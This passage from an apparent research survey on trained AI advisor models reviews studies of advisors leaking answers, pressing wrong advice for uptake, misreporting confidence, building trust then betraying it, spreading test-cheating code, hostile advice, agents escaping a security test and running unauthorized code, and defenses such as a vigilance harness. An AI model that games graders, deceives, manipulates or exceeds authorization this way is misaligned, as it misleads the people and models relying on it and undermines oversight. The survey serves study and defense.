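Unlike plain subtraction, this penalty changes which advice earns the most reward. If κ is 1, advice loses 2 points for making the executor's right answer wrong and earns 1 for correcting a wrong one. Advice that corrects three answers in ten and makes two others wrong raises accuracy, but it earns less reward than advice that changes nothing. The penalty therefore favors caution on tasks the executor can already do. The reported experiments do not test the penalty separately from the rest of the method.

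### Advice that changed the response

*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes a with-and-without comparison that requires no extra executor runs. Its method, AdviSD, combines GRPO with lessons from failed attempts. After an imperfect attempt, a separate model reads the whole record and picks out up to five points where the advice should have been different. Some of these corrections are not worth learning. For example, an executor that already searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking would benefit from better advice about the identifier, but not about searching.

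To choose among the corrections, the method takes the executor's recorded response and has the advisor model calculate how probable that response was, once with the advice in the prompt and once without:

contrast = average over the response's tokens of (log probability with advice − log probability without advice)

A contrast near zero means that the advice hardly affected the advisor's prediction of the response. The method keeps a correction if the contrast exceeds a threshold in either direction. It sets this threshold before training by inserting advice from unrelated tasks and finding the contrast that only 5% of this advice exceeds. In one run the threshold was 0.41, so the advice had to make a typical token about 1.5 times more or less probable. For each correction the method keeps, a copy of the advisor that can read the correction acts as the teacher, and training moves the advisor's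 token probabilities toward the teacher's.

The contrast roughly measures how much advice changes a response, but it doesn't show whether the advice helps, because harmful advice can change a response as much as helpful advice. It also relies on the advisor's predictions, which may differ from what the executor actually does.

Agrawal and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why irrelevant corrections do harm. Suppose an advisor chooses between two kinds of advice. When the choice affects the result, corrections favor the better kind 80% of the time. When it doesn't, the corrections are irrelevant and favor each kind half the time. An advisor that learns only from corrections settles at the average of the log-odds of these two rates, weighted by how common each type of correction is. If the two types are equally common, it gives the better advice 67% of the time. As the advisor improves,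 failures that advice can prevent become rarer while other failures continue, so a larger share of the corrections is irrelevant. Once that share reaches three quarters, the rate of better advice falls to 59%. Discarding more of the irrelevant corrections raises it again.

The main tests paired a Qwen3-8B advisor with two executors on BFCL-v3, a set of tool-use tasks that run over several exchanges with a user. The scores are averages over three training runs.

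| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| GRPO alone | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| GRPO and all corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| GRPO and a random selection of corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| GRPO and low-contrast corrections | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The random version kept as many corrections as AdviSD's rule would have, so learning from fewer corrections does not explain the gain. Low-contrast corrections were slightly worse than no corrections, as the simplified model would predict.

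AdviSD's advisor can also write a marker meaning "no advice", which leaves the executor's prompt unchanged. In one booking task, the advisor gave no advice while the executor correctly asked for missing passenger details. Later, after the user had said any travel class within budget would do, the advisor told the executor to book economy. An executor without the advisor asked the user to choose a class and never made the booking.

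In one training run, the advisor stayed silent at 23.8% of decisions early on and 43.5% late in the run. The contrast is always zero when the advisor gives no advice, so the method keeps any correction that replaces silence with advice. Without these corrections, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

### Learning from graded runs

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trains the advisor with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The method first uses the executor's failures to build a short list of strategies and a longer list of specific reminders, such as covering every company named in a question. It then runs the executor on every training question under each strategy, including one that adds nothing, and grades the answers. If no strategy beats adding nothing on a question, the label for that question is to add nothing. A model that can see the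 grades and the correct answer chooses reminders from the list. A small advisor then learns to predict the whole set of advice from the question alone.

The executor runs happen once, before training. For a financial research agent made by Samaya, where Koyluoglu works, testing four strategies on 1,819 questions required 7,276 runs at about a dollar each. The trained advisor raised the agent's score on a public benchmark from 52.9% to 56.6% and its cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0% and cost $1.81 per question. In a test with the teacher's advice, removing the specific reminders eliminated the gain. Adding a round of reinforcement learning did not improve the advisor.

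Because the method compares complete results, a strategy that the executor ignores scores the same as adding nothing, and the advisor learns to leave the prompt alone. But a strategy can also be labeled best by luck. On a test of writing database queries, choosing the best recorded result among nine strategies for each question would have raised accuracy by 20.1 points. When Koyluoglu reran each question with its winning strategy, the gain was only 11.3 points, presumably because some strategies had won by chance. The trained advisor raised accuracy by 3.1 points, so most of the remaining difficulty was in predicting the right advice from the question.

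Some useful advice can be produced without training. On a simulated shopping site, the full advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Just telling the executor to click the buttons for the required size and color raised it to 19.4%, and a simple text-matching rule can generate that instruction from the user's request.

### Strategies the executor can carry out

Correct advice can still be too vague or too difficult for a particular executor to follow. Lingam and colleagues define a strategy's "executability" as the chance that an executor succeeds with it. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) defines a strategy's usefulness similarly, estimates it from repeated attempts and trains a separate predictor to rank strategies.

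ExecTune trains a small advisor, Qwen3-1.7B, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. To produce the fine-tuning examples, a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is given a problem and its solution and writes a strategy. The executor then tries the problem with that strategy. If the executor fails, the strong model revises the strategy, and if it succeeds, the strategy becomes a training example. The reinforcement learning stage uses GRPO and the reward with the penalty for harm. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two sets of programming problems. The executor was Claude 3.5 Haiku for mathematics and the older Claude 3 Haiku for programming.

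| Advisor | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Untrained | 73.5% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.1% | 76.7% | 84.2% |
| Advisor Models method | 84.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| ExecTune | 93.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

Unlike Advisor Models, ExecTune started with examples from a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of training for executability. The test of a strategy also measures only whether the executor succeeded. The executor's instructions allow it to use its own approach, so on an easy problem it may pass while ignoring the strategy. If it succeeds 90% of the time alone and follows the strategy 10% of the time, even a strategy that always leads to a wrong answer would pass in 81% of trials.

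The advisor may also learn to solve the problem itself. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Polezhaev and colleagues found that after a few hundred training steps the advisor increasingly supplied solutions for the executor to copy. Outcome reward encourages this, because the advisor earns the maximum reward when its solution is correct and the executor copies it. Its training results are then little evidence of whether it can guide another model. This risk is smaller when the executor must gather information that the advisor has not seen.

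ExecTune tries to prevent copying by having a judging model score each strategy's quality from 0 to 1, with an automatic 0 if the strategy contains the answer. The reward is the executor's result plus this score multiplied by a weight γ. A leaked solution that always works gets a reward of 1, while an honest strategy that works 80% of the time and has a quality score of 0.8 gets an average of 0.8 + 0.8γ. Leaking the answer therefore still gets a higher reward when γ is below 0.25, unless the developer adds a further penalty. Before training, the small advisor scored 73.4% on GSM8K by itself, slightly more than the executor it was advising, so it could supply many of the answers.

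## How an advisor gains influence without better advice

Outcome reward encourages a good advisor to be persuasive, but it also penalizes pressing wrong advice. Other ways of scoring an advisor reduce or remove that penalty.

### Rewarding uptake

A developer might reward the advisor for uptake, meaning that the executor acts on its advice, because uptake is visible at once and the result of a task may come late or never. Suppose the advice is right with probability *q*, and the executor follows right advice with probability f₁ and wrong advice with probability f₂. A reward of 1 for each accepted suggestion then averages

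qf₁ + (1 − q)f₂

Raising the advisor's accuracy, *q*, increases the uptake reward only in proportion to f₁ − f₂, the difference between how often the executor follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice. If the executor can't tell right advice from wrong, the difference is zero and greater accuracy doesn't increase the reward. Raising f₂ increases the reward as long as some advice is wrong. For example, suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time and the executor succeeds 60% of the time when it rejects advice. If the advisor gets the executor to follow another 10% of the wrong suggestions, an uptake reward rises by 0.02, while an outcome reward falls by 0.012.

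Even a small uptake bonus added to outcome reward can do harm. If the advisor receives an extra *b* for each accepted suggestion, wrong advice earns it *b* when the executor follows the advice and an average of *s* when the executor doesn't, where *s* is the executor's chance of succeeding without the advice. The advisor therefore gets more reward by pressing wrong advice whenever *b* is greater than *s*. A bonus of 0.2 is harmless on tasks the executor solves 60% of the time without the advice, but not on tasks it solves 10% of the time, where it most needs good advice.

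Developers have long trained language models on human approval, which is close to uptake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects whether the outputs people approve are correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A second model, which predicted human preferences, provided the reward. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

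| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. They learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. Nobody had asked them to do this. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models.

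The same incentive applies to an advisor that is rewarded when its advice is followed, but the effect may not be the same size. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were people in a hurry. An executor can run every test it has, although the logic-puzzle experiments suggest that it often won't. It may also respond to different cues than people do. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models were less persuaded by peers that claimed to be certain.

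A small advisor could still learn to be very persuasive, at least to people. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about a study of 77,000 people, reports that further training made small open models as persuasive as the strongest ones. According to the British government's AI Security Institute, the techniques that increase persuasiveness also reduce factual accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to reward the advisor only for results, not for how often its advice is followed. Asking users whether the advice helped is a poor substitute for measuring results. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment on financial decisions in which 87% of participants called an advisor helpful although it had secretly steered them toward a worse option. But rewarding results still leaves the advisor an incentive to persuade,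 and someone or something has to grade the results.

### Pleasing the grader

A grader is the program or model that assigns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches a model to do what the grader rewards even when the developer wants something else. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary behavior doesn't show which one the model is following. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

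Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement-learning run.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Højmark and colleagues think this happens because figuring out what a grader rewards works on many different tasks.

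None of the tested models was an advisor, these versions of o3 had no safety training, and the conflict came from false documents. The result matters most for an advisor whose reward depends on a judging model's opinion of its advice, as part of ExecTune's does. Such an advisor can raise its score by writing advice the judge rates highly, whether or not the executor can use it. If the reward depends only on whether the executor's program passes a thorough set of tests, the advisor can raise its score almost only by helping the executor.

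The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases in which the grader's preferences differ from the developer's aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail here. A model that correctly predicts the grader in the new cases still gets full reward, so training cannot penalize the strategy behind its answers. Tests of reward-seeking can also fail, because some models identified the set-up as a test and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

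### Trust scores that reward exaggeration

An advisor can state how likely its advice is to be right, and the executor can use the accuracy of those estimates to decide how much to trust the advisor later. If the advisor's reward depends on that trust, the formula for scoring the estimates determines whether the advisor gets the most reward by reporting its actual confidence.

Suppose the advisor estimates that an event is 70% likely. Its error is the distance between the probability it states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

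| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an advisor's belief is *b* and it states a probability *p*, its expected absolute error is b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p. When *b* is above one half, this error falls as *p* rises, so the advisor minimizes it by reporting 100%. Squared error, the Brier score described earlier, is lowest on average when *p* = *b*, the property that makes a score proper.

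Scoring by absolute error removes information that the executor needs. An advisor that is 55% confident and one that is 95% confident would both report 100%. An executor that is 80% confident in its own answer should generally reject the first advisor's answer and follow the second's, but it couldn't distinguish the two advisors from their reports.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied a forecaster that combines predictions from several experts, who play the part of advisors. Each expert has a weight, and after each outcome the forecaster applies the rule

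new weight = old weight × (1 − η × error)

where η sets how quickly the weights change. The experts are selfish in the sense that each one reports whatever maximizes its own expected weight. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one thinks an event 49% likely while the other is certain of it. Their beliefs average 74.5%. Under absolute error, the first expert reports 0%, the average report falls to 50%, and the forecaster faces a tie.

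With squared error, the usual weighting methods already make honest reporting an expert's best strategy. The problem is harder when the forecaster's own performance is measured by absolute error. The forecaster can still score the experts with a proper scoring rule, but that score no longer matches the error it is trying to minimize. The table compares the forecaster's total error with the best expert's in the worst case over a long run.

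| Forecaster | Honest experts | Selfish experts, honesty-inducing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the outcome with more weight behind it | 2 times | at most 3.41 times |
| Picks at random in proportion to weight | 1 time | at most 2.62 times |

If a forecaster always picks the side with more total weight and uses the standard rule for updating weights, selfish experts can push its error to at least 4 times the best expert's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that, under mild conditions, no method for selfish experts can match the guarantees available with honest ones.

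### Competing for a share of influence

Scoring advisors by squared error no longer guarantees honest reports when they compete for influence. An advisor's influence usually depends on its share of the total weight the executor assigns, because doubling every weight changes nothing. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that an advisor can then gain by misreporting.

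Suppose eleven advisors have equal weights and η is 0.5. One thinks an event is 50% likely, and the other ten report 0%. If the event happens, those ten lose half their weight, so any weight the first advisor keeps is a larger share of the total. Accuracy therefore helps it mainly when its rivals are wrong. Its best report is about 62%, which raises its expected share from 11.47% to 11.56%. The gain is tiny, but the report is 12 points above what the advisor believes. With many more rivals, the best report approaches 67%.

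Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive with a different rule:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

The average gives more weight to advisors with larger shares. Under this rule, an advisor's share changes linearly with its own error, so an honest report gives it the highest expected share. The shares still add up to 1 without rescaling, the step that had let advisors benefit from misreporting.

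Encouraging honesty reduces accuracy only slightly if the executor hears every advisor in every round. With four advisors, 1,000 rounds and the best choice of η, the executor's total error can exceed the best advisor's by at most about 75, or 0.075 per round. On forecasts of American football games, the method did about as well as a similar standard method that does not encourage honesty.

An executor that pays for each consultation will usually hear only one advisor per round. The guarantee for that case, again with four advisors and 1,000 rounds, is about 890. Since the error in a round can't exceed 1, the total can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. After 100,000 rounds, the guarantee is still about 0.19 per round. The method did much better on the football data, but *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) showed that no choice of the method's settings avoids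 the slow worst-case rate.

Both rules assume that an advisor considers only its share in the next round. An advisor with a longer horizon might accept a loss now to gain more later. For this case, Freeman and colleagues adapted a lottery from forecasting competitions. One advisor wins each round, and the executor follows whichever advisor has won most often:

chance of winning a round = (1 − own error + average error) ÷ number of advisors

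An honest report maximizes the chance of winning each round, and an extra win never hurts the advisor, so it has no reason to sacrifice one round for another. But the lottery adds a lot of randomness. If two advisors have average squared errors of 0.1 and 0.3, the better one wins 55% of rounds and is ahead after 100 rounds only about 84% of the time.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) proves that a version of this lottery still does nearly as well as the best advisor in the long run. The proof assumes that an advisor treats the rounds as independent and cares only about being selected, so it doesn't cover an advisor that benefits from a particular decision, such as buying one product instead of another.

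### Building a record and spending it

The economist Joel Sobel modeled that kind of advisor in 1985. In each round, the advisor knows a fact that a decision-maker needs. The decision-maker acts on the advisor's message and then learns the truth. Some decisions are more important than others. The advisor is either a friend, with the same interests as the decision-maker, or an enemy, with opposite interests. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to gain the decision-maker's trust, then lie when a decision is important enough. The enemy loses all influence once the decision-maker discovers the lie.

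The timing of the lie depends on what the enemy would give up. Suppose influence is worth 1 per round, and the enemy values each later round at 0.9 times the one before it. All its future influence is then worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

The enemy does better by betraying when betrayal earns over 9 more in that round than honest advice would. If the enemy values each later round at 0.99 times the one before it, the threshold rises to 99. In a round that the enemy knows is the last, any extra gain is enough.

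A long record of honest advice on minor matters may therefore be weak evidence of honesty on important ones. Suppose a decision-maker thinks an advisor is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and knows that an enemy would lie only when the stakes are high. After ten true messages about minor matters, the chance that the advisor is a friend is still 50%, because both types would have sent them. The Beta count described earlier would put the same advisor's reliability at 0.92.

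The count also penalizes betrayal lightly. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a long perfect record, one wrong suggestion lowers the estimate from 0.92 to 0.83. An executor that is 0.7 confident in its own answers would keep following the advisor, so the advisor would lose no influence over it. The advisor could even give wrong advice every fifth time, on whichever tasks it chose, and its estimate would never fall below 0.71.

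One remedy is to weight errors by the harm they cause. If the wrong suggestion counted as ten errors, the estimate would fall to 0.48 and the executor would stop following the advisor. A harsher rule, closer to Sobel's model, would end all trust after any error. But it would soon discard most good advisors, because even an honest advisor that is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 rounds without an error. Forgiving errors gives an advisor more reason to betray the executor. If the executor ignored the advisor for only three rounds after an error, the advisor would benefit from betrayal whenever it gained more than about 2.4.

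The executor could also limit how much depends on any single suggestion, and require independent evidence above that limit. The right limit depends on what the advisor stands to gain, which the executor usually can't observe.

Sobel's incentive is weak for an advisor trained on one task at a time, because the advisor gets no reward for influence over later tasks. The incentive would be stronger if training covered long sequences of tasks and rewarded the advisor for the executor's trust, or if the advisor had aims of its own that lasted beyond a single task.

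### Advice that cheats the test

Scoring the executor's results works only if the score reflects real success. When a test has a loophole, advice that exploits it can get the maximum reward. Suppose an advisor writes eight pieces of advice for a programming task. In one, it successfully tells the executor how to make the tests report success without solving the problem. Three of the seven honest pieces also lead to a pass. The group's average reward is 0.5, so GRPO scores the cheating advice at +1, while the honest pieces average −0.14.

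*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies how such cheating passes from one model to another. The researchers gave small models background documents about a testing system with known weaknesses, then trained them with GRPO to pass its tests, and the models learned to cheat. The researchers then showed these models' passing programs to other models, which had to solve different problems. The table gives the share of the second group's programs that cheated when the programs they were shown came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

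| Model that read the programs | After 3 programs | After 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A much weaker model could therefore lead some stronger ones to cheat. Ability alone did not determine which models were susceptible, since GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheat. These models read example programs rather than advice, but the cheating also spread through written plans, which are similar to advice. The trained models put cheats into their plans, and untrained models carried them out.

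Cheating could continue after the original source had gone, as each model learned from the previous one's passing programs. Hu and colleagues analyze when a small share of cheats will grow. Suppose each model reads *k* programs, cheats with probability θ if exactly one of them cheats, and solves a problem honestly with probability *u* if none do. While cheats are rare, their share of passing programs changes at each step by a factor of about

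k × θ ÷ u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.6 if models solve 80% of problems honestly and 2.5 if they solve 20%. Honest solutions crowd out cheats on easy problems, but few exist to copy on hard ones. This fits the experiments, where cheating persisted mainly on hard problems. In one chain, the comments justifying the cheat also became more persuasive from step to step.

Fewer cheats got through when either the coder or a separate model reviewed the code before submission, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. A more direct remedy is to score the work again with a stricter test that the program can't interfere with. Hu and colleagues used such a test for auditing, but it blocks only the loopholes its designers have thought of.

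An alternative is to read the advice. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for another, the executor, to raise the executor's reward, which is close to training an advisor. They built three tasks whose rewards favored bad behavior. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the executor earned its reward on those by giving that answer.

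The rewritten instructions often led the executor to exploit the flawed reward, and they usually explained plainly how to do it. A monitoring model detected the cheating more often in these instructions than in the written reasoning of models that had learned the same tasks through reinforcement learning. When another model deleted the lines that encouraged cheating, the executor cheated less and performed better on the real goal.

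In the main tests, however, the researchers told the deleting model which cheat to look for, and in most runs they explicitly asked the rewriting model to search for cheats. The cheats were also simple. A trained advisor may keep its strategy in its weights and write only "the answer is C", and a reader couldn't tell from that advice that it came from a hint. Developers also can't read Opus 5.5's advice in Anthropic's tool, because it is encrypted.

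### Questions without a checkable answer

Some decisions have no right answer against which to score advice. An analyst may have to choose between two reasonable ways of measuring a farm's productivity, and no later event will show that either was correct. The advisor's influence on such a choice can still be measured, but its accuracy is undefined, so the choice can't contribute to a trust score.

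*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, measured this kind of influence in a trial with people rather than models. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Anthropic's coding agent to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory program. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and each session took about an hour, according to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026).

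The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, followed by the recommendation. For each of these, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. Coin flips set the agent's options, so participants who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. The 86% rate is what we would expect if the agent settled 72% of the choices and participants made the rest independently. The agent's assigned preferences also predicted 82% of participants' final recommendations in an exploratory analysis, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's own recommendation, set by a separate coin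 flip, had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points. Checking only that recommendation would therefore have missed much of the agent's influence.

Participants' own accounts did not reliably reflect that influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

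The trial can't show that the participants deferred too much, because both options were reasonable. The agent also helped them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those with it, so ignoring the agent to avoid deferring too much would lead to more seriously flawed analyses.

The researchers suggest that an agent should give the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may help only partly, because participants who had already taken a side were still 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends standing instructions that make the agent point out each judgment call and explain why an analyst might choose differently. This would make the judgment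 calls visible, but the agent would still write the arguments on both sides.

A developer could run the same kind of trial on a model executor by randomly assigning the advisor's preference and counting how often the executor adopts it. This would measure the advisor's influence without requiring a right answer, but not how much influence the advisor deserves. The 86% figure doesn't predict the result. The nearest evidence for models is Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's word test, where peers changed many choices that had no single right answer.

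## Hostile advice and false credentials

Training can make an advisor misleading by accident. Someone can also instruct an advisor to mislead, or give it a name and credentials it does not deserve.

### Helpful and hostile advisors

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured what they call vigilance, an executor's ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. They tested six models from six companies in three environments:

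- Web Navigation has four tasks. The executor follows links between real web pages to find a safe download of a video game demo. It fails if it reaches a virus or runs out of moves.
- Online Commerce has ten tasks. The executor picks the best of four listings for an item and has to avoid a scam.
- Code Merging has ten tasks. The executor picks one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one properly fixes a security flaw, and the executor can't run the code.

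The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer to every task and wrote one or two sentences of advice at each step. A helpful advisor argued for the right action, while a hostile one argued against it or for the worst action. The executor was told only that the advice was a suggestion from an external advisor. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the six models.

| Environment | Alone | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
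|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online Commerce | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code Merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Hostile advice cut success by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In Online Commerce, executors with a hostile advisor did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random.

There are few tasks, especially in Web Navigation, which has only four. Each is worth 25 percentage points there, and together they make up a third of the overall average. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to zero in Web Navigation is a difference of three tasks. But success fell in all 18 combinations of model and environment, so the direction of the effect is clear.

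Skill at a task did not predict vigilance. Across the 18 combinations, success when working alone correlated at only 0.28 with success under hostile advice. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so a moderate link remains possible.

Robinson and colleagues also asked the executors to rate the advised action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Ratings averaged −0.47 for hostile advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust the advisor naively. Similarly, in the earlier logic puzzles, models adopted solutions they rejected when asked to judge them. Some of the ratings were weak, however. Opus 4.8 rated hostile suggestions only slightly below zero (−0.17), and good steps in Web Navigation averaged just +0.05.

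### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the advisor's arguments away from the executor's own reasoning. At each step it makes three separate calls to the model:

1. The first call reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action.
2. The second call does not see the advice. It rates the situation that the action would lead to, giving a value *v* between −1 and 1.
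3. The third call sees neither the advice nor the rating, and chooses an action of its own.

The harness keeps a trust score for the advisor, λ, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the advisor is helpful and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if it is hostile. Bayes' rule then gives a target, and the score moves part of the way toward it:

target = λ(1 + v) ÷ [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

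new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (target − λ)

The factor |v| gives ratings near zero little weight. Finally, if the advised action differs from the executor's own choice, the harness follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the executor succeeds alone.

Suppose τ is 0.7. A rating of −0.5 sets the target to 0.25 and lowers λ to 0.44, so the executor keeps its own action. A rating of +0.5 raises λ only to 0.56, which is still below τ. The executor can follow the first piece of advice only if the rating is about +0.9 or higher. After one rating, λ can be at most 0.75, so an executor with a higher τ would reject even perfect advice the first time. This matters in Online Commerce and Code Merging, where each task involves only one choice.

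The researchers compared the harness with a simpler defense, a warning in the executor's instructions that the advice could be helpful or manipulative.

| Set-up | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Executor alone, no advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness recovered most of the performance lost to hostile advice. However, it kept only 2.7 of the 19.9 points gained from helpful advice, contrary to the abstract's claim that it retains this benefit. With these settings, using the harness was almost the same as ignoring the advisor.

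A lower τ worked better in the two single-choice environments. If τ is 0.5, the harness follows the first piece of advice whenever its rating is above zero. The table shows averages across Online Commerce and Code Merging, where the executors scored 67.3% on their own.

| Set-up | Hostile advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.3% | 95.0% |
| Harness, τ = estimated success alone | 65.0% | 77.5% |
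| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 56.7% | 96.7% |

On these tasks, the lower setting gives the higher average unless more than about 70% of the advice is hostile. A τ of 0.2 is too low because even the worst rating lowers λ only to 0.25 on the first step, so the harness always takes the advice. At that setting, success under hostile advice fell to zero in both environments. In Web Navigation, executors with a τ of 0.5 did worse than when working alone, whichever kind of advisor they had.

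The harness depends on accurate ratings. Robinson and colleagues also ran tests in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, where models rated bad moves too favorably and the warning protected executors from hostile advice better than the harness did. The harness never rates the executor's own action, so it can't compare that action directly with the advisor's suggestion.

### Experts and official answers

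An advisor can also gain influence through apparent authority. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm. But when another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, the first agent took the post as authorization and ran unauthorized code.

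Researchers can change the label on a piece of advice without changing its content. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added notes to trivia questions, and every note on a given question named the same wrong answer. In every model with downloadable weights that it tested this way, a hedged note changed the fewest answers and a note citing a verified source changed the most.

The effect is much smaller when the advice includes an argument. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gave models the same two-sentence rationale, attributed to either an anonymous source or an expert. On average, the expert label raised models' rate of reversing their answers by only 2.0 points. For the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, it raised the rate by 3.6 points compared with a neutral description of the source.

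A label can also affect how a model rates an answer without affecting what the model does with it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer slightly higher when the prompt said they had written it than when it said another assistant had. But they corrected wrong answers every time under both labels.

### Models that trust their own kind

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether models defer more to members of their own group. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly alone, and the model then had to reply with a single letter. The prompt assigned the model and its peers to groups by an arbitrary color, by model family, or by whether they were AI or human. The table shows how often the twelve models adopted the wrong answer, which was 13.3% of the time without group labels.

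| Type of group | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The increase for a model's own family and the decrease for humans could both be due to chance. The arbitrary colors produced the largest gap. Claimed credentials also affected the models, even though they had no way to verify them. Models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the prompt described the peers as safety-aligned and 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned.

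One peer giving the right answer did not reliably help. When that peer came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when all seven peers were wrong.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models could reason before answering. With reasoning, they adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% with peers from their own group and 5.6% with peers from the other group. These differences were not statistically significant, though the color labels still had a small effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 3 to 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently.

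Lower rates for outsiders do not show better judgment, because the majority was always wrong.

### Labels that decide who gets the work

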